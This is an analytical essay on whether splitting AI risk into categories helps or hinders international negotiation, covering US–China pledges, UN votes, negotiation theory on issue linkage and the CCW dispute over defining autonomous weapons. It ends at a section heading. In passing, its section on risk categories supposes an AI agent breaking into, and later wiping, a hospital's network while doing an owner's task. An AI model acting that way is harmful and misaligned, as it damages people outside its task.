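# Does breaking AI risk into categories help or hinder international negotiation?

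## The ways AI risk is divided into categories

Governments negotiating over artificial intelligence (AI) can treat it as one subject or divide it into separate risks, systems, uses or items of hardware. Dividing it, or decomposition, can help because rivals who disagree about most of AI may still agree about some part of it. But negotiating one part alone leaves states with less to trade, and they can argue over what each part covers. Whether decomposition helps or hinders agreement depends on how negotiators divide the subject, what they want the categories for, and what rules they use to make decisions.

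When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they made one general pledge on AI risk and one specific pledge. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and agreed that any decision to launch a nuclear weapon should stay under human control. The general pledge does not specify any system or action, so it is hard to imagine either government breaking it. The nuclear pledge covers one specific decision, and the two presidents agreed to it even though Biden was also pressing Xi at the meeting over Taiwan, trade, cyberattacks and support for Russia's defence industry.

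A narrow subject does not always make agreement easier, though. In November 2025 the First Committee of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, which handles disarmament and security, voted on two resolutions on the same day. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the resolution on military AI as a whole passed by 166 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, while the one on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The nuclear resolution also asked more of a few powerful governments, so the difference in votes may not be due to scope alone. It called on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to keep humans in ultimate control, while the broad resolution mostly asked states to study the subject and exchange views at a three-day meeting. The United States had also voted for a similar broad resolution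 in 2024 but voted against this one, so its position changed even though the category was the same.

States can also disagree over broad texts. In November 2026 another UN committee approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected.

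### Four ways to divide the subject

One way to categorize AI risks is by the source of the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and the making of biological or chemical weapons with the help of AI. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, from unreliability to loss of human control over it. Systemic risks are effects on society at large, such as those on jobs and people's autonomy.

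Classifying AI risks by the source of harm suits scientists well enough, because different sources call for different remedies. It is awkward for rule-makers, because the source may become clear only after the event. For example, an AI agent might break into a hospital's network. This would be malicious use if a criminal had told it to, but a malfunction if it had been doing a harmless task for its owner, and the software could be identical in both cases.

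Governments can instead divide AI risk by system, naming an object such as a class of AI model, a kind of weapon or a chip. Officials can often count or measure objects, which is a large advantage when governments don't trust each other. Naming the object is difficult, at least for models. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law and AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems, and people often use terms such as "foundation model" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

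AI risk can be divided by what people use a system for, such as sorting school applicants, approving home loans or choosing military targets. This lets a government treat the same model leniently in one setting and strictly in another. But a use is generally harder for outsiders to observe than an object, especially inside another country's armed forces.

The remaining way to divide AI risk is by severity. The European Union's AI Act has four tiers of risk (minimal, limited, high and unacceptable) and attaches different duties to each, up to a ban. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, points out that legislators assign specific applications to these tiers, so in practice the Act divides risk by both use and severity. Most schemes in use combine criteria in this way.

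Severity can also enter a category through an adjective such as "major". After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what they had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase covers far more than the second. A program that reroutes a supply truck makes a military decision, but hardly takes a major military action. Anyone drafting a treaty would have to choose between the two readings, but nobody has to while the understanding is only spoken.

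### What a category is for

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* separates three purposes for defining AI. Computer scientists define it to build it and to settle what counts as their field. Other researchers define it to study its effects on society. Regulators define it to specify what they intend to govern. For regulators, the review argues, definitions that focus on impacts or capabilities usually work better than definitions of a system's technical form.

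A category can serve four purposes in international negotiation. The least consequential is description, which is the only purpose of a risk taxonomy, an ordered list of kinds of risk with no legal effect of its own. For example, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) narrowed its 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. This left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, but did not change any government's obligations.

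A category can also determine what delegates discuss and in which forum. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, has a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it regulates. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), roughly weapons that pick and attack targets without human intervention. Other military uses of AI have come up elsewhere, for instance at UN talks in Geneva in 2026. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that many participants there insisted that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but that they reached no consensus on what to do about military AI.

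A category has greater consequences when it fixes the scope of a legal rule. An agreement's scope definition states which activities it covers, and the parties remain free to pursue any others. Finally, a category can trigger a licence requirement. Governments keep control lists of goods, software and technology that exporters may not ship without permission, and they often set a threshold, a number above which the rule applies. Bessent also used a category of this kind in his remarks after Shenzhen, when he said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced AI chip that China could buy under licence.

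A boundary case is a system or activity that could reasonably fall on either side of a category's edge. How much its placement matters depends on what the category is used for, as an old export rule shows. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" and, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts, initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Someone surveying the world's computing power could call a machine rated at 200 million either high-performance or ordinary without misleading anyone, as long as a footnote explained the choice. But a manufacturer with a foreign buyer had a reason to contest the threshold, because the difference between a rating of 190 million and one of 200 million could decide whether the sale needed the government's permission. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold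 six times within a decade.

The review calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification". Rule-makers choose a word or number to stand in for what they care about, but it fails to match their goal, either because they misunderstood the technology or because the technology changed. The review's other international example is the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s. The drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union later developed a fractional orbital bombardment system, which could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

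Better drafting can prevent some of this. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose criteria the review adopts as a starting point, asks that a legal definition of AI cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. These aims conflict. For example, an influential definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) described AI as a system producing "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This is fairly precise, but O'Shaughnessy notes that it arguably excluded programs that generate pictures and text. A later European draft had to add "content". Looser definitions that compare machines with human intelligence stay usable for longer, but they give a court or an exporter much less guidance.

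Policymakers must also choose how broad a definition should be. A definition that covers only complex modern systems is easier to enforce, but it can miss harm caused by older, simpler ones. In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams, British regulators set school-leavers' grades with an algorithm that used decades-old statistical methods, and the protests led senior civil servants to resign. A broad definition is harder to enforce and can cover too much. In 2017 New York's city council created a task force to examine the city's use of "automated decision systems". At one hearing, a city agency argued that the task force's definition might include simple calculations such as spreadsheet formulas. O'Shaughnessy writes that by the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems should be subject to oversight.

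He advises starting with a broad scope, narrowing it only where enforcement or a specific harm requires it, and letting regulatory agencies fill in and update the technical detail. This is sensible for a legislature but harder to follow in a treaty, where there may be no agency to delegate to and the parties may have to negotiate each change.

### What counts as help and hindrance

Five things bear on whether a division has helped a negotiation:

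- whether the states reached an agreement at all;
- how soon they reached it;
- how much it bound them, on a scale that runs from a joint statement to enforceable law;
- how many of their disputes concerned the boundaries of categories;
- whether the categories survived new technology.

Dividing AI risk into categories helps negotiation when it leads to an earlier or more binding agreement without too many boundary disputes or later revisions. It hinders negotiation when states spend their time arguing over where categories begin and end, or agree on categories that soon stop matching their concerns. A division can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The two governments made the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons without negotiating a treaty, but it wasn't legally binding. The computer threshold had legal force but became badly outdated.

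An agreement on a narrow category is weak evidence for dividing AI risk into categories if the states would have signed a broader text just as readily, and a failure to agree is weak evidence against doing so if they would have rejected any text on the subject. The American votes of 2024 and 2025 show how much can change when a government's interests, or its view of them, change.

### The consensus rule

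Procedure matters here as much as wording. Many international bodies decide by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no participating state objects. This is slightly weaker than unanimity, because a state can let a decision pass without endorsing it. The World Trade Organization's rule is written in a treaty footnote. *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision-making* (Van den Bossche) cites the footnote, under which consensus exists if no member present at the meeting "formally objects to the proposed decision". In the CCW, the rule rests more on practice. The blog Disarmament Insight (2011) observed that the relevant article of the convention does not contain the word "consensus", but that the president of a review conference will establish that no party objects before the conference adopts a new protocol.

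Under this rule, the First Committee's vote of 166 to 5 would have been a defeat. The CCW's review conference in November 2026 came close to testing the difference between this rule and majority voting. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one, but opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to prevent a treaty mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Majority voting has its own weakness, because the General Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of the strongest military powers but cannot make them follow it.

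Consensus affects how categories are drawn because it lets the state that least wants a rule veto the words that set its scope. *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group openly hostile to consensus decision-making, records a complaint of this kind from Panama. Its delegate said that drafters had deleted references to "nominal human input" and "human intervention" from a text on lethal autonomous weapons systems, although most of those present supported them.

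Part of the appeal of dividing a subject is that negotiators can settle the easy pieces and keep them. That benefit can be lost when agreement on each piece depends on agreement on the rest. The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the GGE on LAWS, rests on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Agreement on how to describe autonomous weapons is therefore provisional until states agree on the rules for them, so a state that dislikes the rules can always reopen the description.

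### Disputes about words

Some arguments over a definition are between people who want a rule but disagree about what it should cover. Others are a way of resisting the rule. The two can sound the same, so it helps to look at what depends on the definition. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced in September 2026 that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Many researchers consider those terms quite different, but no obligation depended on the choice, which probably made it easy to agree on.

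The opposite happened at the CCW conference two months later. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a last night on which the states that wanted a treaty gave up one phrase after another. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Russia still reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and by half past three in the morning it had been replaced with "elaborate". Løvold plainly favours a treaty, and part of his account rests on what delegates told each other in the corridors. But Russia kept objecting after each concession on wording, and the head of its delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, so a clearer definition of "negotiate" would not have resolved his objection.

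Someone who proposes a different definition, and accepts the rule once the definition changes, is probably arguing about what the term should mean. Often there is less evidence than that, and the motives are mixed. The New York agency that brought up spreadsheets is an example. A definition that covers spreadsheet formulas is too broad to enforce, but an agency that doesn't want its software inspected also has a strong reason to raise that objection.

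## What negotiation theory predicts about splitting issues

Negotiators usually have some choice about which issues they negotiate. They can split a large dispute into parts and settle the easy ones, or add issues until each side has something to gain. Scholars have recommended both approaches since the 1960s, mostly with arms, trade and territory in mind, but much of their reasoning also applies to AI.

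### Making the issue smaller

Roger Fisher, a law professor at Harvard, argued in "Fractionating Conflict" (1964) for dividing a conflict into smaller issues that the parties can settle separately, which he called fractionation. He observed that countries use arms only when they disagree over an issue, so "issue control" might matter more than arms control.

Fisher argues that the size of an issue depends on who the parties are, what is physically at stake and what principle is involved. It also depends on two kinds of precedent: what the outcome implies for similar disputes, and what each side learns from it about how the other responds to demands. Governments have some control over all of these. Suppose an AI agent run by a company in one country wipes a hospital's records in another. The two governments can treat this as a lawsuit between a company and a hospital, which would not lead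 to war, or as an attack by one state on another, which could.

Fisher expected small issues to make concessions easier. When two countries confront each other over everything at once, conceding any point looks like losing part of a larger conflict. On a small issue, a country gives up little beyond the point itself. Fisher also expected the parties to be able to keep what they had settled while they worked on the rest, so the hardest issue would not hold up the others. He thought they would be more likely to decide each dispute on its facts, too. The Lima pledge on nuclear launch decisions fits this account fairly well, since Biden and Xi made it without resolving anything about Taiwan or trade.

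The obvious worry about splitting issues is that a small concession invites demands for more. Fisher took up the standard example, the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler apparently concluded that they would not fight over his next demand either. Fisher pointed out that he was wrong, and argued that making one-sided concessions leaves a government less willing to make others. One case is weak support for that claim, and because Hitler's misunderstanding ended in a world war, it is also a poor argument for small concessions.

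Fisher thought a subject could be too narrow for agreement, because any change would benefit only one side. He wrote that several countries trying to allocate a single radio frequency will probably fail, but may succeed if the talks cover enough frequencies for each to get one. He advised enlarging a subject until it contains a bargain that benefits everyone, and generally no further.

### Trades that splitting destroys

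*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) analyses what happens when negotiators add or subtract issues and parties. Either move can create or enlarge the "zone of possible agreement", the range of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but either can also shrink or destroy it.

Issue linkage means joining separate issues in one deal, so that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) drew on the economics of exchange to explain how this can benefit everyone. They acknowledged that in most of the well-known linkages of their day, countries seemed instead to be using their power in one area to get their way in another.

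An example with invented numbers shows how linkage can benefit both sides. States A and B are negotiating over AI. Issue X is safety inspections, which A wants and B finds intrusive. Issue Y is the sale of advanced chips, which B wants to buy and A would rather not sell. Issue Z is a hotline for AI accidents, which is mildly useful to both. Issue W, which they take up later, is a ban on a type of military system in which A leads. The table gives each state's payoff compared with having no agreement.

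| Proposal | State A | State B | Passes by consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 5 | −2 | No |
| Y alone | −2 | 5 | No |
| Z alone | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| X, Y and Z together | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| W alone | −10 | 1 | No |
| All four together | −6 | 5 | No |

Under the consensus rule, each state blocks whatever leaves it worse off. If the states negotiate the first three issues one at a time, B blocks the inspections, A blocks the chip sales, and each gains 1 from the hotline. If they negotiate all three as a package, A gets 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 and B gets −2 + 5 + 1 = 4, which is 3 more for each state than if they split the issues.

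Adding the military ban reverses this, because A would lose 6 overall and so reject the whole package, including the hotline. Negotiators therefore have to split the ban off. B cannot win A's agreement to it by offering a concession elsewhere, because B would gain only 1 from the ban and A would lose 10.

If u(i, k) is state i's payoff from issue k, a package passes when the sum of u(i, k) over all its issues is above zero for every state i. States can therefore add an issue to a successful package as long as any state that loses by it loses less than it gains from everything else. In the example, A gained 4 from the other issues, so a milder ban that lowered A's payoff by only 3 could have stayed in the package, although A would still have preferred to leave it out.

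Negotiating all four issues separately gives each state a payoff of 1, and joining all four gives them nothing. The best arrangement joins three and leaves one out, which gives each state 4. In this case, splitting every issue is safer than joining them all, but it misses most of the available gains.

Packages can also help states learn what the others care about. A government bargaining over a single issue has an incentive to call it vital, but when it is bargaining over several, it can admit that some matter less. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) gives the example of President Kennedy, who was still negotiating with the Soviet Union over Laos when he wanted to convince Khrushchev that the United States would make no concessions in Berlin. Admitting some flexibility on one issue presumably makes a claim of firmness on another easier to believe.

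However, the table leaves out most of what makes packages difficult. In it, both states know the payoffs, the payoffs simply add up, and nobody bluffs. Sebenius himself warned of unintended complexity and unforeseen connections between issues. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that he, like Tollison and Willett, stressed the added transaction costs, meaning the extra time, expertise and effort that a larger negotiation takes.

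A package also lets states threaten to block agreement on easy issues to win concessions on others. Once the hotline depends on the chip sales, B can threaten to abandon the hotline unless A sells more chips. Fisher distinguished between linkage as an offer ("you can have X if I can have Y") and linkage as pressure, in which a state acts on an unrelated matter to force a concession. He thought linkage as an offer could be constructive, but that even it tended to shift attention from the merits of an issue to the parties' relative power.

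*Partial Agreements* (2023), from the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), similarly argues that peace negotiators adopt the rule "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" too uncritically, since conditions seldom favour a comprehensive deal. The GGE's draft on autonomous weapons rests on almost the same rule. Without such a rule, though, a state that already has what it wanted can walk away before giving what it promised in return. If A and B agree on inspections this year and leave chip sales until next year, B has to trust A to sell the chips after inspections have begun.

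### Counting the borders

Dividing a subject into categories creates borders for negotiators to argue about. There are at most n(n − 1)/2 borders among n categories, because each category can border n − 1 others and each border is shared by two categories. Three categories have up to 3 borders, and twenty-four have up to 276. Whatever an agreement leaves out also counts as a category, so even a ban on a single kind of weapon has one border with the weapons it permits.

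Real lists have fewer borders than this, because many pairs of categories have no cases that could fall into either. It is hard to think of a program that could be classed as either a loan-scoring tool or a nuclear launch system. Ordered categories, such as bands of computing power, border only their neighbours, so 24 bands have 23 borders, which is one attraction of numerical thresholds.

States have reason to dispute the boundary between two categories only when their obligations differ across it, so the boundaries within a purely descriptive risk taxonomy are harmless. Suppose a treaty sorts twenty-four kinds of AI system into two groups of twelve, and bans one group while permitting the other. Of the 276 possible boundaries between kinds, only the 144 that separate a banned kind from a permitted one would have legal consequences. If the treaty banned only one kind, 23 boundaries would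 have legal consequences. If it required states to report accidents involving any of the twenty-four, none would, although states could still argue about what falls outside the list.

Negotiators who fear boundary disputes can therefore keep a long list of categories and attach fewer distinct obligations to it. Using one broad category instead can still leave many disputes. "Artificial intelligence" has a single boundary, with ordinary software, but a huge number of products lie near it, as the New York task force found when it had to consider spreadsheets. A boundary like that can cause more trouble than twenty boundaries with no real systems near them.

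### Precise rules and broad standards

Negotiators can try to settle boundary cases in advance by drawing an exact line, or they can choose a broad word and leave the cases for later. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Either way, someone has to determine, for example, which driving speeds are dangerous. Doing this in advance takes a lot of work, but it is worthwhile if the same situation comes up thousands of times. The drawback is that a fixed line will prohibit some harmless conduct and permit some that is harmful.

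Splitting a subject into categories does not by itself make a treaty's obligations clearer. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats the level of detail, or how finely the law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour, as a separate matter. A treaty could divide military AI into ten uses and require "appropriate" human control over each, but states would still have to work out what each requirement meant. A treaty that applied one numerical limit to everything could be clearer without any categories.

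Standards are riskier between countries than within them, because often no court has the authority to decide what they require. Each state then judges its own conduct, or the states negotiate again. Even a tribunal may be unable to settle the question. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001) describes a 1981 US complaint about European subsidies for wheat flour exports. The panel had to decide whether Europe had taken more than its "equitable share of world trade", and it ruled that it could not reach a conclusion.

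Clearer law does not guarantee compliance either. The European Union kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after two panels ruled against it. In Davis's data, by contrast, Japan made major changes for sixteen of the twenty farm products on which a panel found a violation. Such rulings had no significant effect on the European Union, although it was more likely to open its markets during the consultations before a ruling. A precise rule seems to help most when a government already minds being found in breach of it.

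Precision also makes agreement harder, because each state can see what it stands to lose. Suppose a limit on some future AI system would benefit each of two states by 3, but whichever turned out to be ahead in building the system would also lose 4. If each thinks it has an even chance of being ahead, each expects 3 − 2 = 1 and is willing to sign. Once they know who is ahead, the leader expects 3 − 4 = −1 and the other state expects 3. The leader will now refuse to sign or insist on a different limit, even though the original limit and its total benefits are unchanged.

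One argument for drawing categories early is that states don't yet know whom the categories will hurt. But drafters also know the least about the technology at that stage, so they are more likely to draw the categories badly. A state that later finds itself disadvantaged by them will want to reinterpret the agreement or leave. Cautious governments may also refuse to give something up before they know how much it is worth.

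### Leaving disagreements open

Diplomats sometimes choose wording because each side can read it differently, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. They can also leave a document's status open, as the GGE did when it put off deciding what legal form its work on autonomous weapons would take. Ambiguity makes sense if the disputed case may never arise, or if relations are likely to be better when it does. Fisher saw a similar advantage in vague precedents, which let a government yield in one dispute and still argue that the next is different, unless the two sides have announced that the first is a test case.

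Ambiguous wording causes trouble when somebody has to apply the text. By then the states know which reading hurts them, and they will haggle over it harder than they would have at the start. "Equitable share" did little harm until a panel had to decide what it meant. AI companies release products so often that an ambiguous category may soon be tested.

Negotiators can also state clearly what they will do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, judges who disagree about the purpose of free speech may still agree that a particular speaker should go free. Maas and Stix (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, apply the idea to the apparent division in AI policy between people who worry about the near-term effects of AI and people who worry about its long-term effects. They argue that the two groups could support some of the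 same policies without settling which concern matters more.

Maas and Stix wrote about researchers and advocates, but the idea applies at least as well to governments. Two states can agree that a human should make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, even if one mainly fears software errors and the other fears that machines would escalate a crisis too quickly. States can agree for different reasons more easily on a narrow commitment than on a broad one, which is a point in favour of splitting.

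States use their reasons for an agreement to decide cases it doesn't clearly cover, so states that agreed for different reasons can disagree about those cases. For example, an AI system might detect incoming missiles and give a president four minutes to approve a response it has already planned. A state worried about errors might accept this if the system were reliable enough, but a state worried about speed would object however well it worked. They couldn't settle the dispute by consulting the agreement, because they never agreed on its purpose.

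One response is to expect revisions from the start. Fisher (1992), in *Coping with Conflict*, compared good conflict management to a working marriage rather than a boundary line that nobody questions again. Proposals for a framework convention on AI take a similar approach, setting general aims first and leaving detailed duties to later agreements. This only helps if the parties return to negotiate the details.

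### Tests on trade, alliances and peace talks

The most detailed evidence that linkage works comes from farm trade, where powerful lobbies make concessions difficult. Davis collected 156 cases from negotiations between the United States and Japan and 114 from negotiations between the United States and the European Union, all between 1970 and 1999. Each case covered one product in one negotiation, and she recorded whether it ended in no liberalization, a minor opening of the market or a major one. She scored linkage from 0, for talks on agriculture alone, to 3, mainly for the Uruguay Round of world trade talks (1986–1994), in which governments had to accept or reject a single package covering industry, services and farming.

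With other factors held constant, moving from no linkage to the strongest kind raised the predicted chance of major liberalization by 70 percentage points for Japan and 41 for the European Union. American threats of retaliation raised it by 38 points for Japan but had no significant effect for the European Union.

Davis's explanation is that negotiating issues as a package brings new people into the argument. In December 1991 the head of the world trade body put every part of the Uruguay Round into one draft. Japan's export association immediately endorsed the whole draft and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. Japan, which had banned rice imports, eventually agreed to allow some. By contrast, at a 1998 meeting of Pacific economies, where each country could open its markets at its own pace, Japanese business stayed mostly silent and the government refused even a small concession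 on fish. Flath, in *Negotiating Trade*, likewise argues that wide-ranging talks make it harder for one protected industry to get its way. By the same logic, if talks covered only AI chips, negotiators would probably hear a great deal from chipmakers and much less from anyone who stood to gain from a wider deal.

These numbers need some caution because much of the evidence on strong linkage comes from a single negotiation, the Uruguay Round, which Davis counted once for each product. It accounts for about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones. That round also took eight years and broke down over agriculture in 1990. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s linked its subjects much more weakly, and governments could choose which of its ten agreements to join. *Agricultural Trade*, Schoppa's review of Davis's later book, notes that the Tokyo Round treated farming as a side issue but made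 great progress on tariffs for manufactured goods. Splitting off agriculture left farm protection largely in place, but it may have made the rest of the deal easier to reach.

Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, adds that Davis recorded what kind of forum states negotiated in, but not whether anyone had offered a trade between issues. Most research on treaties also leaves out failed negotiations, which makes it impossible to tell whether a tactic improves the odds of agreement.

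Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, tried to fix both problems using European military alliances. States usually negotiate alliances and trade separately, so a trade offer during alliance talks is clearly a linkage. He searched diplomatic histories for failed talks and combined them with a database of treaties. The full collection covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 127 ended without an agreement. He then compared talks that included a trade offer with similar talks that did not, matching them on factors such as army size and the number of states involved.

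Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates that an offer of trade raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. Historians may have left out some offers made in unsuccessful talks, which would exaggerate the benefit. Allowing for this, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 points. His data include only twelve trade offers, so a handful of cases could change the result considerably.

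Before 1860, European governments did not yet place much value on free-trade agreements, which makes the period a useful comparison. Poast found that trade offers made from 1815 to 1859 lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though he warns that the sample is small. The payoff example would predict no benefit from these offers, since adding an issue helps only if the other side wants what it offers, but it would not predict harm. One possible explanation, which Poast takes from earlier critics of linkage, is that such an offer can look like a sign of weakness. His later work focuses instead on what the states wanted to begin with. According to a review roundtable at ISSForum, he argues there that alliance talks tend to succeed when the parties' war plans are compatible, and to fail when the plans are incompatible and the parties have attractive alternatives.

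*Chipping Away at the Issues* (Mattes, 2018) examined territorial claims around the world between 1919 and 2001. States that settled part of a claim were much more likely to resolve all of it eventually, but the paper found only limited evidence that partial settlements reduced conflict in the meantime. The link between partial and full settlements is a correlation, and states already on better terms may be more likely to reach both.

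Madhav Joshi and two colleagues found something similar for peace talks in a study of 42 comprehensive agreements and 236 partial ones. The University of Notre Dame's *Partial peace deals may facilitate comprehensive accords, offering roadmap for policymakers, practitioners* reports that parties who had signed more partial agreements later carried out more of the comprehensive one. Long negotiations that produced no partial agreements never did better than short ones. The study measured how well parties implemented comprehensive agreements, so it cannot show whether partial deals made reaching such an agreement more likely.

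In both studies, the same parties usually still had to negotiate the unsettled issues with each other. This may not be true of AI, because governments have sent autonomous weapons to the CCW, chip exports to licensing officials and general AI risks to summits. A state that makes a concession in one of these venues has no assurance of getting anything in return in another.

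## Autonomous weapons: the dispute over the definition

The CCW talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems are probably the longest attempt to negotiate over one military use of AI separately from the rest. They began in 2013, but governments did not agree on a description of these weapons until September 2026. This was difficult partly because militaries already owned weapons near the edge of the category, such as landmines, ships' guns that shoot down missiles automatically, and drones that circle an area until they find a target.

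### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After further meetings, in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. The group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019 but still had not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Some governments thought it didn't need one. In a 2024 submission, the United States wrote that it had considered a working definition unnecessary because international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to all weapons. It had since concluded that states disagreed about the outcome of the talks partly because they disagreed about which weapons they were discussing.

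In 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the group's Dutch Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then presented and repeatedly revised a "rolling text". The group reached provisional consensus on a characterization in November 2024. It used that word instead of "definition" because a characterization commits states to less.

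The provisional consensus didn't last. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a revised version of the characterization from 3 September 2025, further suggestions from 4 September, and the Chair's "additional thoughts" from 5 September. New drafts of the whole text followed in December 2025 and June 2026.

The final session opened on 31 August 2026. The Chair told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, which in places have "little force" for "lethal force". Delegates spent most of the first day and part of the second morning on paragraph 25, which contains the characterization. The transcript for 3 September shows the Chair asking them to leave it alone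 because he was still working on it. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

### What the early definitions covered

Before the GGE had a text, several military powers had their own definitions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises the US Congress, the American definition depends on the human operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, while the British one depended on the sophistication of the machine. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2023 version, which the think tank CNAS (2023) published with comments, covers both lethal and non-lethal force. The United Kingdom reserved the term for systems capable of human-level cognition, and no weapon had that capability.

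China proposed an even narrower definition in a 2018 position paper. A weapon counted as a lethal autonomous weapon system only if it could kill, worked without human control throughout its task, could not be stopped once started, attacked regardless of the circumstances or the target, and learned from its surroundings in ways that could exceed human expectations.

The table applies these three definitions to four kinds of weapon that were already in service.

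| Weapon | US directive | British definition | China's 2018 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No, because the directive exempts mines | No | No, because it cannot learn |
| Ship's missile defence gun in automatic mode | Yes | No | No, because the crew can switch it off |
| Missile that homes in on a ship chosen by an operator | No, the directive calls it semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Drone that hunts for enemy radars on its own | Yes | No | No, because it cannot learn |

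A landmine comes close to meeting China's criteria. It is lethal, needs nobody to fire it, usually cannot be called off and explodes under whoever steps on it. In 2018 China also said it supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. Under China's own definition, such a ban would not have required it to give up any existing weapon. The ban would have applied only to machines that attacked indiscriminately and that nobody could stop. Few commanders would want such weapons, and existing law would already forbid their use.

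### How the wording changed

The GGE's text was initially close to the American definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted of the November 2024 version. The table shows the main sentence in that version, the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the June 2026 draft, and paragraph 25 of the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3).

| Part of the sentence | November 2024 | December 2025 | June 2026 | Final report, September 2026 |
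|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the components are connected | "integrated combination" | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated technological components" | components "operating together" |
| Link to the functions | "enable the system to" | "can" | "can" | "is capable of" |
| Functions | identify and/or select, and engage | identify, select and engage | identify, select and engage | identify, select and engage |
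| Reference to killing | None | None | None | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Who does not intervene | "a human user" | "a human operator" | "a human operating the system" | "a human being operating the system" |

Some of these changes were trivial. "Human" became "human being" because the American delegation found the noun "human" awkward. Replacing "identify and/or select" with "identify, select" mattered more, because a system now had to perform all three functions itself to meet the definition. Norway told the group that accepting this had been a big concession.

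Three sub-paragraphs qualify the main sentence. Paragraph 25(b) keeps a weapon in the category even if its user only damages objects or injures people. Paragraph 25(c) allows states to revise the characterization later. The December version mentioned only excluding certain types of system, but by August the text also allowed for adding some.

Paragraph 25(a), on human choices about targets, changed the most. In December it contained only the rule that a system stayed in the category even if an operator set the parameters of its targets. The June draft kept this rule but referred instead to determining "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". It also excluded systems whose users had determined "the specific target or group of targets". Norway called the June version a "marked step back" because this exclusion narrowed the category again.

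### Which components count

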